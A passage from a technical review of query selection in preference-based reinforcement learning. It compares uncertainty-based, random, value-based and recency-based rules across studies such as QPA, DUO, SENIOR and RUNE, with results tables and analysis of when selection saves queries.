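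This pattern could be due to chance. Doubling the queries per round from 10 to 20 lowered the return with random queries by 7.3, about as much as choosing queries by disagreement raised it in the default setting. Shin and colleagues attribute this drop to other training settings, which they had tuned for 10 queries per round. The differences are also small for this task. The default gain of 7.4 is 2.3 points on the 0-to-100 scale, and every return in the table lies between 95 and 102 on that scale.

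A better test would use at least ten runs per setting, a fixed total number of queries, and a dataset such as the larger maze, where a trivial reward fails. To check whether poor uncertainty estimates explain the lack of gain with only 25 queries, an experimenter could let an ensemble trained on thousands of answers choose those queries. If the gain reappeared, the estimates were the problem. The experimenter could also keep adding answers to randomly chosen queries beyond 100. If the return stopped rising, better queries could not have improved it.

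### Six people as teachers

The trial with six volunteers is a rare comparison of selection rules that uses human answers. The volunteers taught the agent to reach a target in the larger maze. Each person gave 100 answers, and the system trained on 15 of them, chosen at random or by a selection rule. The scores here are raw returns, and an agent trained on the true reward reached 134.6.

| Answers from | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain |
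|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately (average of six) | 119.8 | 117.3 | 116.8 |
| All six together | 122.5 | 122.6 | 103.6 |

Disagreement did better than random queries for two of the six people, and for one of those the margin was 0.01. The study's main text still describes disagreement as the best method with human answers, as in simulation, because it led by 0.1 with the combined answers.

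Shin and colleagues attribute this result to the small pools, since 100 candidates offer less choice than a full dataset. However, the combined pool of 600 also produced only a tie. The test is small, but it gives no support for selection when people answer the queries.

### How many queries does selection save?

Most tests compare returns after a fixed number of queries, but Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counted how many queries each rule needed to bring the agent within 20 points of the best possible return, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their uncertainty rule picks the pair with the largest gap between any two ensemble members' predictions, so it is a form of disagreement sampling. The table gives means and 95% intervals over six runs.

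| Task | Random queries | Uncertainty | Simulated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small artificial problem) | 32 ± 4 | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 |
| Gridworld | 105 ± 11 | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 |
| Four rooms | 92 ± 7 | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 |
| Halfcheetah-random | 108 ± 9 | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 |

In Pace and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty-based selection saved between 34% and 42% of the queries on the last three tasks, and the intervals don't overlap. This is stronger evidence for selection than the results of Shin and colleagues, because Pace and colleagues measured the saving directly and reported the spread. They also had little reason to favor the uncertainty rule, which was a baseline for their own method.

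The paper's own method, in the last column, learns a model of the environment from the recordings, trains a policy for each member of the reward ensemble, and simulates what those policies would do. The teacher then compares simulated clips, rather than recorded ones, from policies that might be best. This method needed fewer queries than the uncertainty rule on every task, with the largest reduction on the artificial one.

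Pace and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short. The part of the limit that comes from errors in the reward is proportional to α/√N, where N is the number of queries. α is 1 for random queries and at most 1 for uncertainty sampling, so uncertainty sampling needs α² times as many queries as random sampling for the same guarantee. A saving of 37%, as on Gridworld, would correspond to an α of about 0.8. On harder problems α can equal 1, which implies no saving. The proof assumes that the set of plausible reward functions is well calibrated, which an ensemble of neural networks doesn't ensure.

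### Ten queries per task

At very small budgets the advantage disappeared. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, trained simulated robot arms on Meta-World tasks with a budget of ten queries each. Their ablation kept the rest of the system fixed and changed the selection rule:

| Task | Random queries | Disagreement | Value-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 ± 9.0 | 78.5 ± 17.8 | 93.3 ± 3.2 |
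| Button press (wall) | 77.2 ± 0.8 | 67.4 ± 5.4 | 77.7 ± 0.1 |
| Door close | 72.3 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.7 | 94.8 ± 1.1 |
| Faucet close | 59.4 ± 8.5 | 48.7 ± 0.6 | 73.1 ± 0.8 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 ± 4.4 | 9.7 ± 8.5 | 79.0 ± 0.2 |
| Reach | 83.3 ± 0.1 | 86.6 ± 0.1 | 88.0 ± 0.5 |
| Sweep | 28.7 ± 1.8 | 18.2 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 1.0 |

Disagreement did better than random queries on three tasks and worse on four. It averaged 56.8, compared with 58.1 for random queries and 83.5 for the value-based rule that Yang and colleagues propose.

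That rule trains a value function for each reward model, which estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from a given state. It then picks the pair of clips whose difference in value varies most across these functions. Suppose one function values two clips at 10 and 4, and another values them at 3 and 9. The differences are 6 and -6, so the pair scores 12. If the second function had valued them at 9 and 3, both differences would be 6 and the pair would score 0. Yang and colleagues argue that choosing pairs by ordinary disagreement uses queries on parts of the task that the best policy never visits.

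Selecting queries by disagreement did poorly, which fits the suggestion that an ensemble needs more answers before its uncertainty is useful. But the value-based rule started from reward models trained on equally few answers and still did well, so a lack of answers can't be the whole explanation. The choice of comparisons seems to have mattered more.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reward mattered when agents learned from their recordings, by training agents on all-zero, random and reversed rewards. On an object-pushing task, zero rewards scored 57.5, almost as much as their full method at 59.1. On sweep, zero rewards, which need no answers from the teacher, scored 29.0. That was about the same as ten random queries (28.7) and better than ten queries chosen by disagreement (18.2).

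## Why does the gain depend on the task?

In a master's thesis, Clarke tried to explain why choosing queries by uncertainty beats choosing them at random on some tasks and not on others. Clarke tested seven possible reasons for the mixed results of 2017. The first five concern the system: how it trains its reward models, picks its queries and estimates uncertainty. The last two concern the task, and Clarke concluded that these mostly determine whether uncertainty-based selection helps. The experiments used two very small environments, so the explanations may not carry over to walking robots or Atari games.

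### The CartPole experiments

Most of the experiments use CartPole, a standard task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. The usual reward is one point per step, so any two clips of equal length would tie. Clarke's simulated teacher therefore used a reward of −1 when the pole or cart goes out of bounds and zero otherwise.

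The system follows the 2017 loop but trains five reward models instead of three and restarts the agent from scratch after each feedback session, so that outdated rewards don't interfere with its learning. The candidate pool is still ten times as large as the session needs. Clarke compared random queries with information gain, entropy sampling, disagreement sampling and variation ratios. Variation ratios scores a pair by the probability that the ensemble's mean prediction gives to the less likely answer. With only two possible answers, this ranks pairs exactly as the entropy of that mean does, so any difference between the results of variation ratios and entropy sampling is due to chance.

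The main measure is the number of answers needed before the agent solves the task. It directly shows how many answers selection saves, which the 2017 ablation couldn't show.

In a first experiment with 40 runs per method, none of the four rules differed significantly from random query selection. Results varied widely between runs, and agents sometimes did worse when their reward model was trained on more answers.

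### Retraining and batch size

Clarke first suspected the way the 2017 system updated its reward models. It kept training the same networks as new answers arrived, so they had been trained on early answers far more than on late ones. Their uncertainty about recent behaviour might then stay too high, and the selection rule would keep choosing queries about behaviour the teacher had already judged.

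To test this, Clarke compared networks that kept training with networks that restarted from random weights after every five answers. Over 20 runs, retraining from scratch reduced the number of answers needed both for random queries and for queries chosen by information gain, and the two performed about equally with or without it. Retraining therefore seems to be good practice in general, but it didn't make selection worthwhile.

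Another possible explanation was batch size. The 2017 system chose up to 500 queries at once, which can fill a batch with near-copies of one question. Clarke used information gain to choose queries either ten at a time or one at a time, and the agent needed fewer answers when they were chosen one at a time.

Clarke called this good evidence that large batches are harmful, but the test had no matching runs with random queries. The single-query runs also seem to have retrained the agent after every answer. This would give the teacher more recent clips to judge and reveal sooner that the agent had solved the task. With batches of ten, an agent that could have succeeded after 21 answers is not tested again until 30. Both effects would help random queries too. The experiment was small, with six runs for single queries and 20 for batches of ten.

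### The selection rule and the uncertainty estimate

Clarke then kept the two improvements, retraining and single queries, and compared all four rules again. To test whether the method of estimating uncertainty matters, he ran information gain once with the ensemble and once with dropout. He also ran random queries with both a single reward model and an ensemble. Over 20 runs, no version differed significantly from the others. Christiano and colleagues had blamed their crude estimate of uncertainty for the poor results of 2017, but on CartPole, changing the rule or the estimate made no significant difference.

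The choice of selection rule can matter on larger tasks. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing uncertainty, including an ensemble and dropout, on 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots and mazes, with 12 runs per task and 60 queries per run. Information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random queries at predicting preferences with all five methods. Disagreement and entropy sampling each did worse than random queries with at least one method. Their simulated teacher often guesses when two options are nearly tied, while Clarke's never does, which may be one reason the rules performed alike on CartPole.

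Changing the method also doesn't help if every estimate is poor. Clarke listed three possible causes: badly chosen settings, a programming mistake, or a mismatch between the standard rules and preferences. As an example of a mismatch, suppose the teacher has already preferred clip B to clip A. If the next answer is that C is better than B, the reward model also learns that C is better than A, without a separate question. A rule based only on disagreement over one pair doesn't count this extra information, which a question about two unrelated clips wouldn't provide.

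To check the estimates, Clarke filled half of the pool with copies of one pair, so each session of five queries drew from 50 ordinary candidates and 50 copies of one of them. A good selection rule should ask about the copied pair at most once per session, while random selection should pick it two or three times. Random selection did much worse than on ordinary CartPole, but selection by information gain did not do significantly worse.

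Avoiding the copies is a large advantage in itself. Five random draws from this pool contain only about 3.4 different pairs on average, so random queries would need almost 50% more answers to cover as many different pairs as a rule that never repeats a pair. The test is also easy, because once the networks have trained on a pair until they fit its answer, they agree about exact copies of it. The result makes a serious bug unlikely, but it doesn't show that the ensemble can tell which of two unfamiliar pairs is more informative. The test also doesn't cover the example with clips A, B and C.

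### Tasks that are too easy

The sixth possible reason is that some tasks need too few answers for the uncertainty estimates to become useful. Clarke cited an image-classification experiment in which information gain had no clear advantage until the model had about 50 labelled examples. CartPole took only about 30 answers.

Other work on images supports this. *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) compared uncertainty-based and other selection rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that none reliably beat random choice with fewer than 100 labels. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) argues that with few labels it is better to pick the most typical examples, and that uncertain ones only become useful later. Experiments often begin with a random batch for this reason, as in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*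 (2026).

Clarke's own evidence on this point is thin. One piece is the average information gain that the ensemble assigned to the pool. This average should fall in the version with copies, because a copy of an answered pair provides no new information, but it rose from 0.06 to 0.16 over four runs. Clarke took the rise as a sign that the estimates were poor after so few answers, although they were good enough for the system to avoid most of the copies.

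The other evidence comes from a four-by-four gridworld in which the agent has to reach a goal cell. With no obstacles and a fixed goal, 17% of the clips from an agent that moves at random include the goal. Two random clips then differ in reward about 28% of the time (2 × 0.17 × 0.83), so the reward model quickly learns the teacher's preferences from random queries. As Clarke had predicted, selecting queries by information gain didn't beat random selection, but this was a single run.

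A task can also be too easy because the agent doesn't need a good reward model. Clarke found that some agents solved Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed arm, with an untrained, randomly initialized reward model. Clarke discarded all the results from that environment. Shin and colleagues later found the same problem in many offline datasets.

### Rare informative behaviour

The last possible reason is that the agent may rarely do anything worth asking about. To make informative clips rarer, Clarke shortened the clips to a single step and added a lava cell next to the goal. Entering the lava loses a point and ends the episode. After these changes, about 95% of the random agent's clips had zero reward, 4% showed it entering the lava and 1% showed it reaching the goal.

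Here selection finally helped, and over three runs, choosing queries by uncertainty took fewer answers than choosing them at random. Batches of ten again did worse than single queries. Two other results surprised Clarke. Variation ratios did much worse than disagreement sampling, and random queries did worse with an ensemble than with a single reward model. Comparing the two ensemble versions isolates the effect of selection, but part of the advantage over random queries may come from whatever made the ensemble do worse with them.

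Variation ratios probably performs poorly here because it wastes queries on ties that the reward model already predicts. In this gridworld, about 90% of random pairs are ties, and the teacher labels them as ties. A reward model that has learned this predicts close to 50% for each of them, so variation ratios selects them, as does entropy sampling. Disagreement sampling avoids them.

Clarke concluded that uncertainty-based selection should help when two conditions hold:

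- The reward model needs more than a small number of answers, so there is time for its uncertainty estimates to become useful.
- The agent produces informative behaviour often enough for some of it to reach the candidate pool.

If informative clips almost never occur, random and selected queries both fail. Clarke remained unsure how common that case would be on harder tasks, because a pool only ten times the size of the batch might miss rare clips.

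### How much can selection gain?

A short calculation shows how much a pool of a given size can achieve. Suppose a session asks b queries, the pool holds m × b pairs, and a fraction f of all pairs is informative. Random drawing finds f × b informative pairs on average. Perfect selection would take every informative pair in the pool, which is f × m × b on average, but it can't ask more than b queries. Dividing by the random result gives

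gain ≤ min(m, 1/f)

where the gain is how many times as many informative queries selection finds as random drawing does. Real rules only guess which pairs are informative, so they gain less.

The table applies this to 100 queries with a pool ten times as large as each batch.

| Informative fraction f | Found by random drawing | Most that selection can find | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
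| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |

When half of all pairs are informative, about half of randomly drawn queries are too, so even perfect selection can only double the number of informative queries, however large the pool. When only one pair in 100 is informative, the size of the pool limits the gain. A pool of 1,000 pairs contains about 10 informative ones. With 100 queries, selection can find ten times as many of them as random drawing, but the other 90 queries are still uninformative.

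These are averages, and a single session can do worse. If a session asks ten queries from a pool of 100 and f is 0.01, the pool contains no informative pair 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and then no selection rule can find one. If f is 0.1, some pools hold fewer than ten informative pairs and others hold more than the session can use, so with perfect selection about 88% of queries would be informative on average.

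With a tenfold pool, selection adds the largest number of informative queries when f = 1/m = 0.1. It can then add 90 informative queries per 100, compared with 50 at f = 0.5 and nine at f = 0.01. Based on the frequencies for a random agent, about 9.6% of pairs in Clarke's gridworld with lava contain two clips with different rewards. This environment, the only one where selection clearly worked, was therefore close to the best case, at least early in training.

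Researchers who search for drugs by computer use the same ceiling. *ES-Screen*, a method for ranking candidate molecules, measures its success against the largest number of active molecules a selection could contain, which is the smaller of the number of molecules selected and the number of active molecules that exist.

### Are larger pools the answer?

If informative pairs are rare, a larger pool increases the largest possible gain from selection. When 1% of pairs are informative (f = 0.01), increasing the pool from 100 to 1,000 candidates for ten queries reduces the chance that it contains no informative pair from 37% to about 0.004%. Clarke worried about the amount of computation, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of clips.

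The computation needn't grow that fast. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only each clip's total score, so each network has to score a clip only once, however many pairs it appears in. With 1,000 clips of 50 steps and an ensemble of three, that means scoring 150,000 steps, and arithmetic on the totals then gives predictions for all 499,500 pairs. A pool of 1,400 separately drawn pairs takes 420,000 steps, nearly three times as many. But if only ten of the 1,000 clips show something rare, the top-ranked pairs will keep reusing those ten, and the answers will give overlapping information.

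Some evidence from text suggests that searching for rare pairs helps. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) studied tasks in which a model compares two sentences and up to 99.99% of the pairs have the same label. Choosing training data by uncertainty gave significantly better results than choosing it by fixed rules of thumb. But in those tasks the rare pairs are already in the collection, whereas an agent has to produce them.

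If the agent never produces informative behaviour, f is zero and a pool of any size is useless. Clarke suggested that the agent could sometimes act to create informative clips instead of trying to earn reward. Pace and colleagues later did something similar with simulated clips. *SENIOR* (2025) rewards the agent for visiting states that are both unfamiliar and similar to those the teacher prefers, partly to give the selection rule more relevant clips to choose from.

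The teacher also affects f. On Enduro, the human teachers in the 2017 study rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so they could prefer one clip to another where the simulated teacher rated almost every pair a tie.

### Does the explanation fit the larger benchmarks?

Several results fit the explanation that the gain depends on how many answers a task needs. In the offline experiments by Pace and colleagues, uncertainty sampling saved almost no answers on the one task that needed about as few as CartPole, and it helped on the three that needed more. The results of Shin and colleagues with different numbers of initial queries also fit this explanation, though weakly.

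The larger online tasks need far more than 50 answers, so most of them should leave room for selection to help. Where selection didn't help, as on Walker and Cheetah in the PEBBLE paper, the fixed budget may have been too large to show a gain. Clarke avoided this problem by counting the answers needed to solve a task. Benchmark results depend on the budget as well as the task.

Rare informative behaviour explains Enduro, but probably not the other Atari games. Christiano and colleagues reported that ties never made up a large majority of their Atari comparisons. If two-thirds of the pairs had been ties, f would have been about 0.33, and perfect selection could have found at most three times as many clear answers as random queries. This would leave room for a moderate gain, which a tenfold pool would have been large enough to achieve.

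A bigger difficulty is that clear answers and informative answers aren't the same. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that selection drew more ties but still produced better agents. If ties were uninformative, selection should have hurt there. A better definition would count a pair as informative if its answer changes the reward model in a way that matters to the agent, but that would make f much harder to measure.

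Without a measurement of f, the explanation can fit almost any result, because if selection fails, one can say afterwards that the task needed too few answers or that informative behaviour was too rare. An experimenter with a simulated teacher could test the explanation by labelling every pair in the pool, training a copy of the reward model on each answer, and recording how much each copy's accuracy improves. This would give f before anyone compared the selection rules, and would show whether the gain peaks near 1/m.

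### What the explanation leaves out

This explanation accounts for selection failing to help, but not for it doing harm. Selection should be close to random when there are too few answers to estimate uncertainty well, and no worse than random when no pair is informative. Yet the 2017 system did worse than random queries on some tasks. The cause could be large batches full of near-copies, or a selection rule that favors predictable ties, as variation ratios did in the gridworld. Both are faults of the system and have little to do with how hard the task is.

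It also doesn't explain why the value-based rule of Yang and colleagues did so well with only ten answers per task. By Clarke's account, ten answers should be too few for any estimate of uncertainty.

The gain may also depend on the accuracy a model can eventually reach. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling for classifiers on many datasets, starting from 100 random labels and going up to 1,000. Uncertainty sampling reduced the number of labels needed by a larger factor on datasets where a classifier trained on all the data made fewer errors (rank correlation 0.67). Where that classifier's error rate was below 10%, random sampling needed at least three times as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

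If this holds for reward models, selection should save less when the teacher's answers are noisy. When a teacher answers one query in ten wrongly, a reward model can predict at most 90% of its answers, however many it learns from. Clarke's teacher made no mistakes, so the experiments couldn't show this effect. Clarke also regretted using rewards as sparse as those in the gridworld, because a person would usually see some difference between two clips that both score zero.

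## Should queries be about what the agent currently does?

Asking about the agent's latest behaviour seems to help with walking and running robots when feedback is limited. Hu and colleagues found that random queries about recent behaviour, together with two changes to training, did better than disagreement sampling from a larger store of experience. On robot-arm tasks their gains were small, and another group found none on average. Selecting queries by uncertainty seems to help even when they already cover recent, varied behaviour, though it is unclear how much. Two other methods also use uncertainty to choose what the agent tries next.

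### The argument for recent behaviour

Clarke explained the mixed results by how many answers a task needs and how often informative pairs turn up. Hu and colleagues, who published their work as a preprint in 2023 and at the ICLR conference in 2024, instead blame the kind of behaviour that the teacher sees. Their argument has four steps:

1. Uncertainty-based rules look for answers that make the reward model more accurate across all possible behaviour.
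2. The agent mainly needs accurate rewards for the behaviour that its current policy produces.
3. The pairs that these rules select often show behaviour that the current policy rarely produces.
4. The answers therefore improve the reward model without helping the agent much.

They call this problem query-policy misalignment and support the second step with an error bound. Suppose the reward model is wrong by at most ε per step on average, counting only the behaviour of the current policy. The agent also makes an error of at most α when it estimates long-term reward from those scores. Its estimate of the policy's value is then off by no more than

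value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count less. An error of ε at every step adds up to ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε / (1 − γ). The experiments use a γ of 0.99, so an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. The bound doesn't include errors about behaviour that the policy never produces.

The bound only covers how accurately the agent evaluates its current policy. To improve, the agent must also compare its current actions with others, and the reward model could be badly wrong about those other actions. Hu and colleagues present the bound as intuition for their method and don't claim that it is tight.

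### A test with eight queries

To show the problem on a small scale, Hu and colleagues built a navigation task in which a point has to move from (1, 1) to (10, 10). It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal.

They trained PEBBLE on this task with uniform sampling, disagreement sampling and policy-aligned selection, which uses only segments the agent collected recently. Each run had eight queries, asked one at a time, and each query compared two five-step segments. All three methods chose the first query at random.

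Policy-aligned selection produced a much better agent than the other two rules, which mostly picked segments from places the current policy didn't visit. The reward learned under policy-aligned selection also discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward, which may have made the task easier to learn.

Uniform sampling did badly here too, because random draws from old experience also show outdated behaviour. Misalignment could therefore explain why disagreement sampling often barely beats uniform sampling, because both rules choose from the same clips, most of which are irrelevant. But the ensemble had at most seven answers to learn from when it chose a query. According to Clarke, that is too few to estimate uncertainty usefully, so disagreement sampling might have failed even with recent clips.

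### Results on larger tasks

Hu and colleagues turned the idea into a method called QPA, short for query-policy alignment. On most tasks, it draws random queries from the agent's latest 10 episodes, while their version of PEBBLE uses the latest 100. QPA trains a single reward model and doesn't estimate uncertainty, whereas PEBBLE uses three models and disagreement sampling.

The table gives final returns for six tasks with simulated walking robots and success rates for three Meta-World arm tasks. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs with an error-free simulated teacher.

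| Task | Queries | PEBBLE, disagreement | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
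| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

QPA led on all nine tasks, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. On Walker-walk it led by 414 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference (about 94). On Quadruped-walk it led by 179 points, less than the standard error of about 190. On the arm tasks it led by 5 to 7 percentage points, while single runs typically varied by about 40.

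QPA also did at least as well as PEBBLE with less than half as many queries on two tasks. On Walker-walk, it scored 672 with 60 queries, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. On Cheetah-run, it scored 529 with 60 queries, while PEBBLE scored 499 with 140.

QPA's advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. On Walker-walk, its lead fell from 467 points with 60 queries to 414 with 100 and 292 with 150. With enough answers, a reward model can learn about both old and current behaviour, so it matters less which of them the teacher sees.

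### How much do recent queries contribute?

QPA differs from PEBBLE in two ways that have nothing to do with query selection.

One is hybrid replay, in which QPA takes half of each training batch from the latest episodes, while PEBBLE's agent samples evenly from the whole replay buffer. On Walker-walk, the queries run out after about 200,000 steps. By then, QPA's agent trains on each step from the latest ten episodes about 21 times as often as on each older step. QPA then returns to ordinary replay.

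The other is data augmentation. QPA cuts 20 pairs of shorter segments, each 35 to 45 steps long, from every pair of 50-step segments that the teacher has judged. It gives each shorter pair the teacher's original answer.

Both changes could also help an agent that uses disagreement sampling, so Hu and colleagues added the parts of QPA to PEBBLE step by step. Querying recent behavior improved the results on its own, and hybrid replay alone brought a slight gain on some tasks. They describe the combination as indispensable. Data augmentation helped in most cases. Hu and colleagues show these results as learning curves and don't say how much of QPA's lead comes from each part.

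The best evidence for querying recent segments comes from a test by Hu and colleagues on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run that changed only how segments were selected. They calculated how likely the current policy was to take the same actions as in each queried segment. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's segments. Selecting recent segments raised it and led to significantly higher returns.

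Results were less favourable in an outside test. *SENIOR*, a study of a rival method, compared QPA with an entropy-sampling version of PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks. Each method had 1,000 queries per task on Door Open and Door Unlock, and 250 per task on the other four. The table shows success rates after a million steps, averaged over five runs.

| Task | PEBBLE, entropy | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 82% | 90% |
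| Window Close | 60% | 26% |
| Handle Press | 42% | 80% |
| Window Open | 20% | 36% |
| Door Open | 60% | 60% |
| Door Unlock | 52% | 28% |
| Average | 53% | 53% |

QPA did much better on Handle Press and much worse on Window Close, and the two methods tied on average. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so QPA might do better with more careful tuning. Even so, the tie is consistent with the small gains that Hu and colleagues measured on arm tasks.

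### When is older behaviour worth asking about?

Hu and colleagues tried mixing in older behaviour by taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent episodes. Performance on the walking and running tasks fell. Their explanation is that random draws from the whole buffer find valuable behaviour only by chance.

This test shows that a random old clip is less useful than a random recent one. It doesn't rule out that some old clips are useful, because the test didn't select them for uncertainty or likely reward.

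Old clips can matter because the agent still learns from them, even in QPA. If the model scores some old behaviour too highly, the agent may return to it. The next queries drawn from recent behaviour will then show it, and the teacher can correct the mistake.

If the reward model scores old behaviour too low, queries about recent behaviour may never correct the error. Suppose a robot took a few proper steps while exploring early on and now shuffles on its knees. A reward model that prefers shuffling will keep it on its knees, and each recent query will compare one shuffle with another. A query that shows the old steps could reveal the mistake. Without one, the robot has to rediscover walking by chance. QPA depends on such random exploration, since its performance suffered when Hu and colleagues removed the part of the learning algorithm that encourages random actions.

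The agent also keeps changing after the query budget runs out, and the reward model then needs to be accurate for behaviour that no query has shown. On the Quadruped tasks, QPA's agents at first learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, but stopped improving once the queries ended. When Hu and colleagues allowed more queries and spread them throughout training, QPA's agent scored higher than the true-reward agent on Quadruped-run.

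Very recent clips can also be too similar to compare usefully, which Hu and colleagues suggest is why cutting the store to the latest five episodes didn't always help. But a store of 50 episodes brought no improvement on Quadruped-run. On the arm tasks they used 30 or 60 episodes instead of 10, so the best cutoff seems to depend on the task.

In their example of a wasted query, a robot is learning to pick up blocks, but the teacher's feedback is about not harming people, which doesn't help it grasp anything. That feedback would still be worth having in advance if the robot could hurt someone later. Judging queries by how quickly the agent improves leaves out this benefit.

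As Hu and colleagues point out, on-policy methods don't have this misalignment problem, so it can't explain why disagreement sampling sometimes hurt performance in the 2017 system.

### What does uncertainty add to recent, varied queries?

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, combine uncertainty with two other criteria. Their system chooses queries in three stages:

1. It scores every stored episode by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions, and draws episodes with above-average scores.
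2. It pairs random segments from these episodes and discards any pair on which all three reward models prefer the same segment. It ranks the other pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions.
3. It groups the top pairs by how the predicted rewards of their two segments differ at each step, and asks about one pair from each group.

DUO scores an episode by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the policy gives to each action. Suppose four episodes score −400, −300, −200 and −100. DUO ignores the first two because they fall below the average of −250. It draws the other two in proportion to how far they are above the average. They are 50 and 150 above it, so their chances are 25% and 75%. Unlike QPA's cutoff, which considers only age, this rule can pick an old episode if the agent would still behave that way.

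The second-stage filter works like hard votes and has the same weakness. It would discard pair C from the earlier example and keep the near-tie B, even though C's information gain is far higher.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three walking and running tasks with 200 to 1,000 queries and on four arm tasks with 400 to 10,000. Over five runs, it did better than PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods on most tasks. QPA was slightly ahead on Cheetah-run. On Door Open, all the methods performed about equally well by the end, but DUO learned fastest and needed only about 2,760 queries. DUO doesn't use QPA's hybrid replay or data augmentation, so its lead over QPA probably comes from its queries.

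Some of DUO's lead comes from when it asks its queries. The number of groups varies from session to session, so DUO often asks fewer queries at a time and spreads its budget over more of the training. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' queries similarly on Quadruped-walk, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead. Queries asked later in training show later behaviour, so this result also supports asking about what the agent currently does.

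Feng and colleagues removed each criterion in turn, and the agents did worse each time. This is direct evidence that uncertainty still helps when the queries are already on-policy and varied. Feng and colleagues don't discuss how much each criterion contributes, so uncertainty may account for only a small part of DUO's lead.

Uncertainty-based selection can add less when the queries cover most of the agent's recent behaviour. Ten recent episodes of 1,000 steps contain 200 separate 50-step segments. In the Quadruped experiments by Hu and colleagues, each session had 100 queries of two segments each, enough to show all 200 segments once, so a selection rule could do little more than improve the pairings. On Walker-walk, each session had only ten queries, which showed at most a tenth of the recent behaviour, so a good rule could help more.

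Varied queries can also do well without any estimate of uncertainty. *SENIOR* selects pairs that are easy to tell apart. It takes random pairs from the whole replay buffer, keeps those in which the robot's hand moves around the most, and then picks the pairs whose segments move in the most different directions. This avoids a problem Hejna and Sadigh saw with disagreement sampling, which often showed people two clips that looked identical.

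Adding the full SENIOR method to PEBBLE raised the average success rate on the six tasks in the table above from 53% to 86%. But SENIOR also gives the agent a bonus for visiting rare states that the teacher seems to prefer. An ablation tested the two parts separately on MRN, a different base method that selects queries by disagreement. Adding either the new selection rule or the bonus improved on plain MRN, and adding both worked best.

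SENIOR's selection rule beat disagreement sampling, although it doesn't restrict queries to recent behaviour. The ablation has no version that combines clear motion with uncertainty, so it doesn't test whether adding uncertainty would improve the rule.

### Uncertainty as a reason to explore

A selection rule can choose only among clips that the agent has already produced. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement earlier in the loop, to change what the agent does. Their method, RUNE, trains the agent on

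reward = mean of the ensemble's scores + β · standard deviation of the scores

If three reward models score a step at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The bonus is the standard deviation times a weight β, which starts at 0.05, so the bonus here is initially about 0.012. The reward models can only give scores between −1 and 1, so the bonus never gets much above 0.05. During training, the weight halves every 700 to 70,000 steps, depending on the setting.

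The bonus should reduce misalignment by leading the agent to do things the reward models disagree about, rather than by limiting queries to what the agent currently does. Uncertain clips are then more likely to be recent.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks and ran each version five times. The table shows the final success rates averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Full budget (1,000 to 10,000 queries) | Half budget |
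|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 90% | 82% |
| PEBBLE with RUNE | 97% | 95% |

PEBBLE with RUNE did better on average with half the queries than plain PEBBLE did with the full budget. RUNE also raised the success rate of the updated 2017 method on Button Press from 46% to 64% with 20,000 queries and from 35% to 51% with 10,000.

Some of these gains may be due to a single run. On Door Close with 500 queries, RUNE scored 100%, while PEBBLE scored 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what five runs give if four always succeed and one always fails. Liang and colleagues also tried several decay rates for RUNE's bonus and reported the best results, while plain PEBBLE has no such setting to tune.

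Both versions selected queries by disagreement, so the comparison measures the value of the bonus, not the selection rule. Liang and colleagues also found that RUNE's learned rewards were closer to the true reward on Door Open, but they measured this on a random policy's behaviour. Hu and colleagues consider this kind of broad accuracy less important.

Exploring where the reward is uncertain doesn't always lead the agent towards the goal. In *SENIOR*'s Door Lock experiments, an agent trained with RUNE showed no clear tendency to explore around the lock, while SENIOR's bonus concentrated exploration there. RUNE averaged 60% on the six tasks, a little above PEBBLE's 53%.

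### Uncertainty in planning

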